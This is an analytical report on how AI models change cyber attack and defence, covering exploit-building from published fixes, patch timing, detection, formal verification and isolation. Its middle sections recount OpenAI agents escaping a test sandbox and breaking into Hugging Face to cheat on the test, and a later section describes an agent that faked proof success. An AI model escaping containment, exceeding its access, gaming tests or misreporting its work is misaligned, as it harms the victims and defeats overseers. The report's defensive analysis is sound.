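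Ament and colleagues conclude that developers should keep security fixes private until they can ship them, and ship them sooner. They explicitly make no claim about how open-weight models will change the overall balance between attack and defence. The experiment also left out the rest of a real attack, such as getting the intended victim to visit the page or avoiding detection afterwards.

GLM-5.3 is a trailing model, so the experiment shows what a fairly weak attacker can do with a published fix. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic compared weaker and stronger attackers. They gave several of the company's models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from websites, and asked for a crash and then a working exploit. They also gave the models 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public.

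| Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: flaws the model could trigger | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: flaws the model could trigger | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Windows: full control of the machine | 0 | 8 |

The weaker model could usually identify the flaw from the fix, but it could rarely turn that into an attack. Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Its first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and the fixed version of the browser would not have come out for another 18 days. Anthropic tested the JavaScript engine without the browser's other protections, so these exploits were easier to build than the complete attacks in Epoch's experiment. The difference between the two models is still large, so a stronger attacker can turn many more published fixes into attacks.

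### October 2026

Epoch finished its experiment in October, a month some people began to call Black October because of a wave of critical flaws in widely used software. On 20 October, a forum post revealed that two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, were due to become public two days later. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the post didn't explain how the flaws worked, but PHP's maintainers brought the fix forward to 21 October.

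PHP's maintainers could fix only the four versions that they still support. The security company Mallory counted about 884,000 machines on the internet that reported an older version, 59 per cent of all machines that reported a version. It wasn't yet clear whether the flaws affected the older versions. If they did, the machines' owners would have no official fix to install.

An organisation could also be exposed without knowing that it used PHP. Attackers soon exploited the same flaws in firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) reports that anyone who had installed the 12 October fixes for GitLab, a platform on which developers store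 and test code, had to update again ten days later. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the developers of the operating system Alpine Linux upgraded GitLab, but a flaw remained in Ruby, a programming language GitLab depends on. They discovered this after someone tried to break in. A weak model can help by listing every program and component on a network, which is more laborious than difficult.

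The disclosures made Nathan Lambert of Interconnects reconsider his claim, made a few weeks earlier, that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had happened in the month since its release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by the claim, but he is nervous about it and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word. He now expects a costly period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software, and he gives more credit to people who had warned of instability without predicting disaster. He still distinguishes between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure failing, and thinks only the first has happened so far.

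Lambert's distinction is fair, but it reassures some defenders more than others. A month of critical disclosures means that people are finding and repairing flaws, which helps any organisation that can install several urgent fixes in a few weeks. If an organisation can't install them that quickly, attackers can learn from each disclosure how to exploit a flaw it hasn't fixed.

### Organisations that patch late or never

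The term "trailing edge" for such defenders comes from *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025). The paper cites UK government figures in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication.

Murphy and Stone don't think this is only carelessness, because a small firm could once reasonably expect attackers to ignore it, and could spend its money elsewhere. Like Zhuo and colleagues, they argue that cheaper attacks make that expectation less reasonable. They add that AI will shorten the time between a fix and the first exploits, so a firm that caught up with today's best defenders would still be too slow. They expect many firms to invest only after an attack has hurt them.

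A recent example is OpenEMR, a free program for patient records that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. On 8 November 2026, VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in it and put deliberately vulnerable copies online as decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks came the next day. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses, and some of the attackers stole database passwords and installed back doors. A clinic that took two weeks to respond would have been exposed for about 13 days. Neither the clinic's AI model nor the attackers' would have made much difference, because trying a published flaw on a list of addresses doesn't require a frontier model.

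Official deadlines can also be too slow. In September, attackers began exploiting another GitLab flaw one day after it became public (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA then gave government agencies three days to install the fix (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*). That is very fast for a large organisation, but the attacks had already begun.

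### Lending defenders the stronger model

AI companies try to let defenders use strong models before attackers can, a policy researchers call differential access. A developer widely shares models with modest hacking skills, checks who is using the more dangerous ones, and restricts the most dangerous to a few defenders whose work protects many others.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing was an early example. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October 2026 the company merged it with another programme to form three levels of access. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders and a security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), this was an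 existing model changed to refuse less security work. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its stronger model, Astra, because Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. So even approved defenders had a weaker model than OpenAI's best.

A head start is useful only if defenders finish their repairs before it ends. Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start in building exploits that lasted about four months, until anyone could download GLM-5.3 in August. On 8 September, Anthropic's ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed. Partners had repaired many more in their own products, but most open-source flaws that Anthropic's models had found were still unfixed when attackers gained a comparable tool.

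The main objection to these programmes is that they leave most defenders out. A company that gives others access to a dangerous model has to choose users who can protect it and use it well, and a trailing-edge organisation is rarely one of them. OpenAI partly addresses this by supplying the models to security companies, which build them into products that other organisations already buy. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) presents this as a way to close the growing gap in defence. It should help a hospital that pays for such a product, but not one that can't afford it or whose government is in a dispute with the model's developer.

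In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues for much wider access to AI models. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. They also have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means. Attackers tend to avoid closed models because the developer can monitor them and cut them off, and they can use open-weight models that are only a few months behind. Restrictions therefore mostly hold back defenders. Saxe would make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring for abuse, and have American companies release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but thinks it riskier for much of the world's infrastructure to run on models that China controls.

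Saxe wrote this in July, before GLM-5.3 came out, and cited the absence of any crisis as evidence. The events of October weaken that point but don't refute it. It is harder to know whether defenders would use wider access quickly enough. Murphy and Stone's evidence suggests that many wouldn't, since a firm that leaves available fixes uninstalled for months isn't held back by the lack of a better model. But most of the problems Saxe wants AI to help defenders clean up come from ordinary neglect, such as old software with known flaws, exposed control pages and accounts with too many privileges. A trailing model may well be good enough for much of that work, so wider access to frontier models matters more for the people who write and maintain software than for those who only run it.

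### When nobody lends it

Suppose the attacker has the stronger model and the defender can't get access to one as strong. For flaws that already have a fix, the outcome then depends on the attacker's speed and the defender's update schedule. If a fix becomes visible at a random moment in an update cycle of T days, the attacker needs two days to build an exploit, and everyone installs the update as soon as it is released, users are exposed for an average of (T − 2)² / 2T days. If they take two weeks to install it, the average is T/2 + 12 days. The table also gives the results for an attacker who needs only 12 hours, which is how long GLM-5.3's fastest attempt took.

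| Updates | Installed | Days exposed, two-day exploit | Days exposed, 12-hour exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | At once | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Monthly | At once | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Weekly | After two weeks | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| Monthly | After two weeks | 27.0 | 28.5 |

Even weekly updates, which Firefox and Chrome now have, are too slow to close the gap. If an attacker takes two days to build an exploit from a fix, the exploit is ready before the update for 71 per cent of fixes on a weekly schedule and 93 per cent on a monthly one. But how quickly the defender releases and installs updates matters far more than how quickly the attacker works. Changing from monthly to weekly updates removes more than 11 days of exposure, and installing them at once removes about another two weeks, while an attacker who works four times as fast adds at most a day and a half. A stronger model helps the attacker mainly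 by turning more of the fixes into exploits, as Mythos Preview did.

When the source code is secret, outsiders usually can't see a fix until users can install it, but installing it still takes time. Even Microsoft's automatic update service, which Xiao and colleagues use as an example of fast patching, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 per cent of an organisation's devices and 11 days to force a restart.

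Fast patching doesn't help while only the attacker's model can find a flaw. Suppose the attacker finds one on 1 January and the defenders' models, six months behind, become able to find it on 1 July. If the maintainers need a month to fix it and a hospital needs two weeks to install the fix, the attacker has about seven and a half months to use the flaw against the hospital. Installing the fix the day it is released would shorten that by only two weeks, while scanning the program in January with a model as strong as the attacker's could have shortened it by six months. By July the attacker's model will probably also have improved and found other flaws that the defenders' models can't find.

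The hospital doesn't have to run that scan itself, because anyone with a strong enough model can search shared software for flaws for all its users. This doesn't help if only the attacker has a strong model, for example a state that trained one in secret. It also doesn't protect the newspaper's own system for receiving tips. Nobody else is writing fixes for that system, so scheduling updates more often would achieve little.

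## Detecting and removing an intruder with a weaker model

Some flaws will stay open because nobody has fixed them yet or because only the attacker's model can find them. When an attacker gets in through one, the defender has to detect and remove them before they reach what they want. A model that is months behind at breaking into networks may still be good at this, because the work is different.

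### How detection differs from attack

An intruder usually starts out knowing little about the network. It has to learn which machines exist, which passwords open them and where the valuable data are, and most of these steps leave traces. The defender already knows, or can look up, which staff work at night and which servers normally exchange data. The defender also needs to catch only one of the intruder's many steps. For example, a hospital's model can flag a printer that has begun requesting patient records, even if the intruder used an exploit too complex for the model to analyze.

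Detection is hard because many harmless events look slightly suspicious. Security teams therefore combine weak signals. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 machines and three separate checks. Each day, each check wrongly flags one harmless machine in a hundred and catches half of the machines an intruder controls. Any one check produces about 70 false alarms a week. If staff respond only when at least two checks flag the same machine, they still catch half of the intruder's machines but get only about two false alarms a week. This improvement depends on the checks' errors being unrelated. A software update that triggered all three checks on harmless machines would bring back many of the false alarms.

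The defender also has to keep its own services running. An attacker loses almost nothing when a command fails, but a hospital that disconnects its prescription server by mistake causes the disruption the attacker wanted. The defender's model therefore has to recognise when it should not act.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running its models on the exploit-building test ExploitGym with their usual safeguards off, and the agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat on the test and suspected that Hugging Face might store material that would help.

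An unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity, according to the security news site Breached.Company. The evaluation group METR found that roughly 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

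Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. Most of the times below come from a detailed summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The times of the first file read and the first command come from Breached.Company.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, 02:28 | Took the first action that Hugging Face could later recover, still outside its systems |
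| Thursday 9 July, 04:01 | Began running commands on another company's customer's server, which became their base |
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | Read files from a Hugging Face production server |
| Saturday 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their first command there |
| Saturday 11 July, 19:53 | Gained full control of a machine |
| Saturday 11 July, 21:23 | Connected that machine to the company's private network |
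| Saturday 11 July, 22:43 | Used a stolen credential with administrator rights on several groups of machines |
| Sunday 12 July | Explored the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Took their last action, after staff had cut network access |

In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the forum user skybrian quotes the company's estimate that the attack lasted "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure. Reports of four and a half days include the time the agents spent preparing outside it.

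The agents got in through the system that processes datasets uploaded by users. The settings in one dataset made Hugging Face's server return its own files, including passwords, and a later dataset made the server run the agents' commands. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), reproduces the company's summary, which reports about 17,600 recovered actions. On 11 July alone there were 7,677, or more than five a minute. Most failed, but the failures made the successful steps harder to see. Hugging Face staff had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new routes, according to the company's explanation quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

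The agents gained the most access by stealing a credential that several groups of machines shared. An ordinary setup error had given it administrator rights on all of those machines, so the agents needed no new exploit after the theft.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the fullest list of what the intruders reached. They ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging system. They also downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they are known to have read was five datasets that seem to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related test.

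Some of Hugging Face's defences did block what the agents tried. A list of permitted addresses stopped an early attempt to make the company's servers fetch outside content, and network rules kept the agents out of the main production database. One GPT-5.6 agent asked for a wider list of machines and for stored secrets, and the system denied both requests. Agents with access to the source code proposed a change and triggered an automatic test of it, but the change never became part of the company's software.

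The record still has gaps. OpenAI's report describes more access than Hugging Face had reported in July. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't rule out that some data left the network.

### How the company noticed and removed the agents

AI raised the first alarm. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security records, and a combination of signals flagged the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure doesn't name the model, so it's unclear from this case whether a model weaker than the attacker's would have noticed the agents.

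The alarm didn't reach the right people quickly. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the AI system connected the signals correctly but rated their severity too low and didn't alert the staff on call. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so staff probably didn't begin to respond until Monday, after the agents had been inside all weekend. The agents took 3 hours and 46 minutes to get from their first command to full control of a machine, so an urgent alert within the first hour would have given staff almost three hours to prevent this.

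Once staff responded, they found the part of the dataset system that had let the agents in, turned it off and cut the agents' network access. They then closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, writes for the training organisation SANS that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered pieces of test code that looked just like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence, and rebuilding was safer than trying to tell the test code from real rootkits.

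OpenAI had stronger models but took longer to recognise what was happening. It detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent get forbidden internet access, but the people who led the response to a related incident in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. At both companies, staff or software had detected warning signs, and the delay came from misjudging them or failing to pass them on. A stronger model might have judged the signs better, but having one did not prevent the delay at OpenAI.

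### Refusals and the switch to GLM-5.2

Staff also had to work out what the agents had done, and they first turned to hosted frontier models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because it involved sending them large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

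The company then ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. GLM-5.2 trailed the released frontier models by four to seven months and was probably further behind the agents' unreleased main model.

AI agents running on GLM-5.2 went through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face reports that they took hours, instead of the usual days, to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The attackers had split up, scrambled and compressed much of their data, and a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. GLM-5.2 helped staff decode the rest. Because the model ran locally, the attack data and the passwords in it stayed inside the company.

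GLM-5.2 had unusual advantages. During the response, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs, which few victims ever see, from the outside server the agents had used as a base. The logs also contained the key to unscramble the data. If the attackers had used sound encryption and kept the key elsewhere, even a frontier model would probably have failed to decode the data.

Some outside evidence supports Hugging Face's response. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and warned the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. But nobody gave the same evidence to a frontier model with its safeguards off, so we don't know what GLM-5.2 missed.

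Strong models can also make mistakes in this kind of work. METR and Redwood Research spent about $400,000 over six days on AI models to help analyse the agents' records. According to Breached.Company, the investigators found the models "often unreliable", partly because they sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. A defender should therefore check an AI reconstruction against the raw logs before relying on it, especially where it concludes that the intruder did not touch something.

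### How much credit the weaker model deserves

Hugging Face staff removed the agents by turning off a service and cutting network access. The company describes using GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack, and TechNode (2026) likewise calls the work forensic. Some press reports overstated the model's role, including Fortune (2026), which wrote that Hugging Face had used it "to combat the attack it was experiencing". The analysis did not contain the attack, but it could help staff find stolen credentials and leftover access, which matters because an intruder who keeps one working password can come back.

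The company's defenses didn't fully hold, either. The agents reached five datasets that seem to contain the test-related material they wanted. They gained nothing from it only because most of them already had the correct answers and wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading software would also check how they had found those answers.

The agents had administrator rights on at least one group of machines for almost 40 hours, from Saturday night until Monday afternoon. A criminal gang could have used that time to delete data or encrypt it for ransom. The agents only simulated the destructive commands they sent to the company's cloud services. The harm was therefore limited by the agents' aims as well as by the company's defenses.

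The case does support the narrower claim that a weaker model can be good enough to investigate an attack by a stronger one, because reading a record of an attack is easier than inventing it. The weaker model had to recognise how the attackers had used two flaws in Hugging Face's software, which were unknown until the stronger model found them.

### The argument about open models

Many security specialists concluded that defenders need models they control. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose a capable model, test it and have it running on their own machines before an attack, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Lee agrees, because an organisation under attack may not be able to wait for a provider to grant it an exception. Piracy Monitor's *First publicly documented fully autonomous attack by an AI model* reports that Gadi Evron of the Cloud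 Security Alliance, an industry group, wants defenders to have access to both commercial and open-weight models with strong security skills.

The main objection is that attackers can use the same models. Forkast advises defenders to keep an open-weight model ready, but also notes that users can easily remove the safeguards from such models. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon be about as capable as its agents. If that happens, anyone could run the next group of agents that attacks a company like Hugging Face.

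Limiting open-weight models would not have prevented this attack, since the attacking models were closed and had never left their developer's control in the ordinary sense. It would have deprived Hugging Face of GLM-5.2, the open-weight model it used to investigate. But GLM-5.2 was already public, so the case is weak evidence about whether developers should release much stronger open-weight models. Those models would help attackers build exploits, and Hugging Face did not need one that capable for its investigation.

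A small organisation may also lack the hardware. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for organisations without powerful servers. Another replied that GLM-5.2 can run on four small specialised computers. A newspaper could probably afford these, but it would still need someone who knew how to set them up and judge the model's answers.

### Defending while services keep running

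*Cybersecurity AI*, the 2025 study of competitions between AI agents, offers more controlled evidence. In each of its 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team spent 15 minutes defending its own machine and attacking the other's. The defending agents could log in with full rights, while the attacking agents had only the other machine's address. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025.

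| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Fixed at least one flaw in their own | 25 | 54.3% |
| Fixed a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

If fixing a single flaw counts as success, the defenders did almost twice as well as the attackers. But more than half of the teams that fixed something also had a service interruption. Defending agents often changed unrelated settings, such as remote login, and people sometimes had to redirect them. If a hospital gave such an agent full control of its servers, the agent's repairs might do more harm than an intruder would.

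The results showed no clear difference between attack and defence once services had to stay up, but there were too few teams to conclude that the two were equal. The results are consistent with anything from a 14-point advantage for defence to a 22-point advantage for attack. The strictest measure also favours the defenders in one respect, because it counts matches in which the attackers failed to find a way in.

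The study used the same model on both sides, so it can't show how much a defender loses by having a weaker model. According to the study, tests of defence under attack seldom require services to stay available. AISI's simulated company network has no active defenders.

A better test would have one frontier model attack the same network many times while testers varied the defending model. They would record how long each defender took to notice the attack and remove the attacker, how much downtime resulted, and whether the attacker reached its goal. If a six-month-old defending model did nearly as well as the newest one, the published lag would matter little for detecting and removing intruders.

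### Whether more computing power helps the defender

A defender might try to make up for a weaker model by letting it work longer. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested how far this works for attack and for investigation in *Beyond Success Rate*. For attack, models attempted 39 challenges from hacking competitions. For investigation, they searched security logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. Each model attempted every task three times. Kassianik and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if runs costing more than $0.80 had counted as failures.

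| Model | Attack, $0.80 limit | Attack, full run | Investigation, $0.80 limit | Investigation, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

For Opus 4.8 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash, a larger budget helped much more with attack than with investigation. GPT-5.5 was an exception, partly because it already solved nearly all the attack tasks cheaply. When the researchers doubled V4 Flash's spending limit for investigations from $2.10 to $4.20 in a new run, its score rose only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent. It reached a limit on the number of messages in 14 of its 93 attempts, which may have lowered its score.

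A plausible explanation for the difference is that a model in a hacking challenge can keep trying commands until one works, and it usually knows when it has found the answer. In an investigation, a model that has overlooked the important log entry tends to run more searches that don't help. V4 Flash used its tools about seven times as often as Opus 4.8 and still scored 21 points lower. It also cost more, $43.50 against $28.80, even though it is a cheaper model. A hospital that chooses a trailing model to save money may therefore spend more on investigations and get worse results.

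The gap between models can also be larger in investigation than in attack. GLM-5.2 solved 73.5 per cent of the attack tasks, close to Opus 4.8's 76.2 per cent in the main comparison. But it earned only 68.2 per cent of the investigation points, against 93.9 per cent for Opus 4.8. Kimi K3, also open-weight, earned 87.1 per cent. A defender who relies on attack results could therefore badly underestimate how far a model lags at investigating intrusions.

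These scores have a serious weakness, because the log data have been public since 2017 and some models seem to have learned the answers in training. Opus 4.8 earned half the points from the questions alone. Fable 5 earned only 14.6 per cent that way but 88.4 per cent with the logs, so most of its score probably reflects real investigation. It beat GLM-5.2 by 20 points, which suggests that memorised answers don't explain the whole gap. The tests also gave models more help than a real investigator gets, since 23 of the 31 questions came with findings from earlier questions.

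In the same study, Fable 5 refused all 117 attack attempts but only 5 of the 93 investigations. Hugging Face probably met more refusals because it sent the models actual attack code, while the study's investigations mostly involved questions about logs. GPT-5.6 Sol at first refused 106 of the 117 attack attempts. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, it solved 87.2 per cent of the attack tasks. Its investigation score fell from 91.4 to 78.8 per cent between the same two periods. Kassianik and colleagues warn that other things had also changed, so verification may not explain either change.

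Kassianik and colleagues tested each model on its own, and *Cybersecurity AI* set a model against itself, so neither study had a weaker model defend a running network against a stronger one. The claim that a weaker defender can catch a stronger intruder therefore rests mainly on the argument that defenders know their own network and see many of the intruder's steps, and only partly on tests.

### What to rehearse before an attack

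A defender should first practise getting an alarm to someone who can act on it. The hospital could hire testers to imitate an intruder on a Saturday night and measure how long it takes someone to cut them off. If it takes until Monday, a better model won't help much. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day.

That person also needs to know which systems they may turn off. The hospital can list in advance which systems staff can disconnect at once, which need a doctor's agreement, and how each department would work without them. The defending agents in *Cybersecurity AI* often interrupted services, so the hospital might let its model disconnect an office laptop by itself but only recommend action on a server that holds patient records. It should then run a simulated attack to test whether the model keeps to those limits.

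Hospital staff should test the model for investigations separately, using real attack code and old logs from incidents whose outcome they already know. This would show refusals as well as mistakes. The large difference between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 is a good reason to try several open-weight models. A hospital that also wants a hosted frontier model should apply for verified access now and check that the model works on the same material.

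Lee recommends placing many decoys in the network, such as fake passwords and servers that no employee has a reason to use. AI agents that try every password they find are likely to try the fake ones, and almost any use of one indicates a real intruder. This gives a weak model a much clearer signal than thousands of slightly odd events. The newspaper could put a fake administrator password among its old files and set up an alert that wakes someone up if anyone tries to use it.

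Staff should practise rebuilding a system from clean copies and replacing every password that could have leaked, even for systems the intruder is not known to have reached. If they can do both quickly, they rely less on their model to work out what happened. Hugging Face replaced credentials even for groups of machines that the agents had not directly entered. A hospital should measure how long this work takes for its most important system, because its doctors may have to work on paper until it is finished.

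## Protections that do not depend on the defender's model

A weaker model makes a defender worse at finding flaws and often at investigating intrusions. But some protections work without any model and rule out a whole class of attack, so even an attacker with much better AI has to find a different kind of attack.

Suppose three in five of the invented newspaper's flaws, at every level of difficulty, are errors in how programs use memory, and the newspaper switches to software in which such errors can't happen. If nothing else changes, the attacker's chance of reaching the confidential files falls from 13 per cent to about 4 per cent. A model five times as good at finding the hard flaws would help about as much, but the newspaper may have no way to get one.

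### Memory-safe languages

A program keeps its data in numbered places in memory. In older languages such as C, the programmer has to keep every write inside the space reserved for it. If a write goes past that space, an attacker who controls the data can overwrite whatever lies next to it and sometimes take over the program. The FreeBSD flaw that several companies tested their models on was a mistake of this kind.

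Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Go prevent a program from writing data outside the memory set aside for it. Their compilers reject some dangerous code before it runs, and the running program checks other memory accesses and stops if one is out of bounds. The attacker's skill makes no difference, because the out-of-bounds write never happens.

Because the program stops, though, an attacker may still be able to crash a hospital's prescription server. The language also doesn't prevent a program from showing one patient another's records. The wolfSSL flaw, which let software accept the wrong kind of signature, could just as easily occur in Rust. Programmers can turn off the checks in parts of a program, or call older C code that never had them. Rewriting a large program can take years, but a defender choosing between two products can ask which language each one uses.

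### How a proof works

Formal verification can rule out many more kinds of flaw. It shows by mathematical proof that a program behaves correctly for every possible input, and it has four parts:

1. The specification states precisely what the program must or must not do.
2. The program is the code itself.
3. The proof is a chain of small logical steps showing that the program meets the specification.
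4. The checker is a small program that tests whether each step follows from fixed rules, and accepts or rejects the proof.

This function copies a message into a buffer, a reserved block of memory with 16 slots numbered 0 to 15. The sender supplies n, the length of the message.

```
i = 0
while i < n and i < 16:
    buffer[i] = message[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The specification is that the function writes only to places 0 to 15, for any message and any n. Testers could try a million messages and still miss one that makes it write elsewhere. The proof covers every message with one statement, that i is between 0 and 16 whenever the loop starts a pass.

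The statement is true on the first pass because i starts at 0. If it is true at the start of a pass, the write in that pass goes to a position from 0 to 15, because the loop continues only when i is below 16. Then i rises by one, to at most 16, so the statement is true at the start of the next pass. Together, these two steps cover any number of passes.

If the programmer had typed "i <= 16" by mistake, the loop could run with i equal to 16 and write outside the buffer. The second step would then fail, and the checker would reject the proof.

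### Using a proof from a stronger model

Checking a proof takes no skill, even when finding it took a great deal. The checking program applies the same rules no matter who or what produced the proof. A hospital can therefore use a proof from a model it doesn't trust, as long as it checks the proof on its own computers. It can't do the same check on a stronger model's opinion that some code is safe, because a wrong or dishonest opinion may look like a correct one.

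A weak model's failures are also easier to see in formal verification. In *Vero* (2026), AI agents fully verified a software repository in 82 of 344 runs, although GPT-5.5 met about 87 per cent of the individual specifications when it wrote both code and proofs. A failed run leaves a proof missing, so the defender knows which part has no guarantee, whereas a model that misses a flaw when reviewing code reports nothing wrong.

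The defender still has to get the specification right. The function above meets its specification but has a serious flaw. If a sender claims that n is 16 but sends only five characters, the function reads 11 places past the end of the message and copies whatever is there, perhaps part of a password. The specification restricts where the function writes, but not where it reads. A function that does nothing would also satisfy it. A hostile supplier of both the program and the proof could hide a back door in anything the specification leaves out, so the defender should write its own specification or get one from someone independent. That may be hard for a small organisation. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that machine-checked proofs depend heavily on the wording of the theorem, which human experts often have to check.

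AI agents also sometimes cheat. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes having agents write and verify security software for the German company secunet. When one agent couldn't prove some statements, it set the proof tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives several cases in which an agent's own checks passed even though its work was wrong. In one, a verified tool could still print the wrong verdict. Independent reviews and tests caught these errors. A defender should run its own copy of the checker and look at every assumption and every piece of code the proof leaves out.

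### What verification costs now

People used to write these proofs by hand, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the effort this took. General-purpose coding agents can now do much of that work.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million, or roughly 240 per line of code. The project took 102 days, including the time to build the method, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The researchers didn't have to read the proof, because a proof checker verified it, but they planned the work in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their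 paper.

Their main theorem concerns what a user sees on the screen. If the user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed error messages. This requires a kernel without buffer overflows, mistakes when several processors work at once, and many other bugs. The theorem also covers unverified programs running inside xv6's sandbox, and these programs can't corrupt the kernel.

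The FreeBSD kernel is more than a thousand times as long as xv6, so a hospital shouldn't expect anyone to verify all its software soon. Small, critical parts are a more realistic target. Philipp reports that three modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI costs. One of them took roughly six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp regards this single comparison as only a rough guide. For most of his modules, he proved only the absence of errors such as writing outside a buffer. He switched from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8 during the project and saw no difference in quality, which suggests that a defender doesn't always need the newest model for this. At these prices, the newspaper could try to verify the part of its tip system that reads files from strangers.

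### Isolating networks and keys

Isolation removes the route between attacker and target. If a hospital's scanner isn't connected to any network, nobody can attack it over a network, however good their model is. Complete isolation is often impractical because doctors need the images, but a one-way link can send images out without letting outsiders send commands in.

Defenders can isolate keys as well. A hardware security module is a device that decrypts or signs data with a secret key but never releases the key. An intruder who controls the hospital's server can use the module to decrypt records, but only until the hospital removes the intruder, because the key can't be copied from the module. The newspaper could keep the key for its tips on a computer that never goes online, and carry the encrypted tips to it on a memory stick. A malicious file might take over that computer, but would have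 trouble sending anything out unless somebody carried the stick back.

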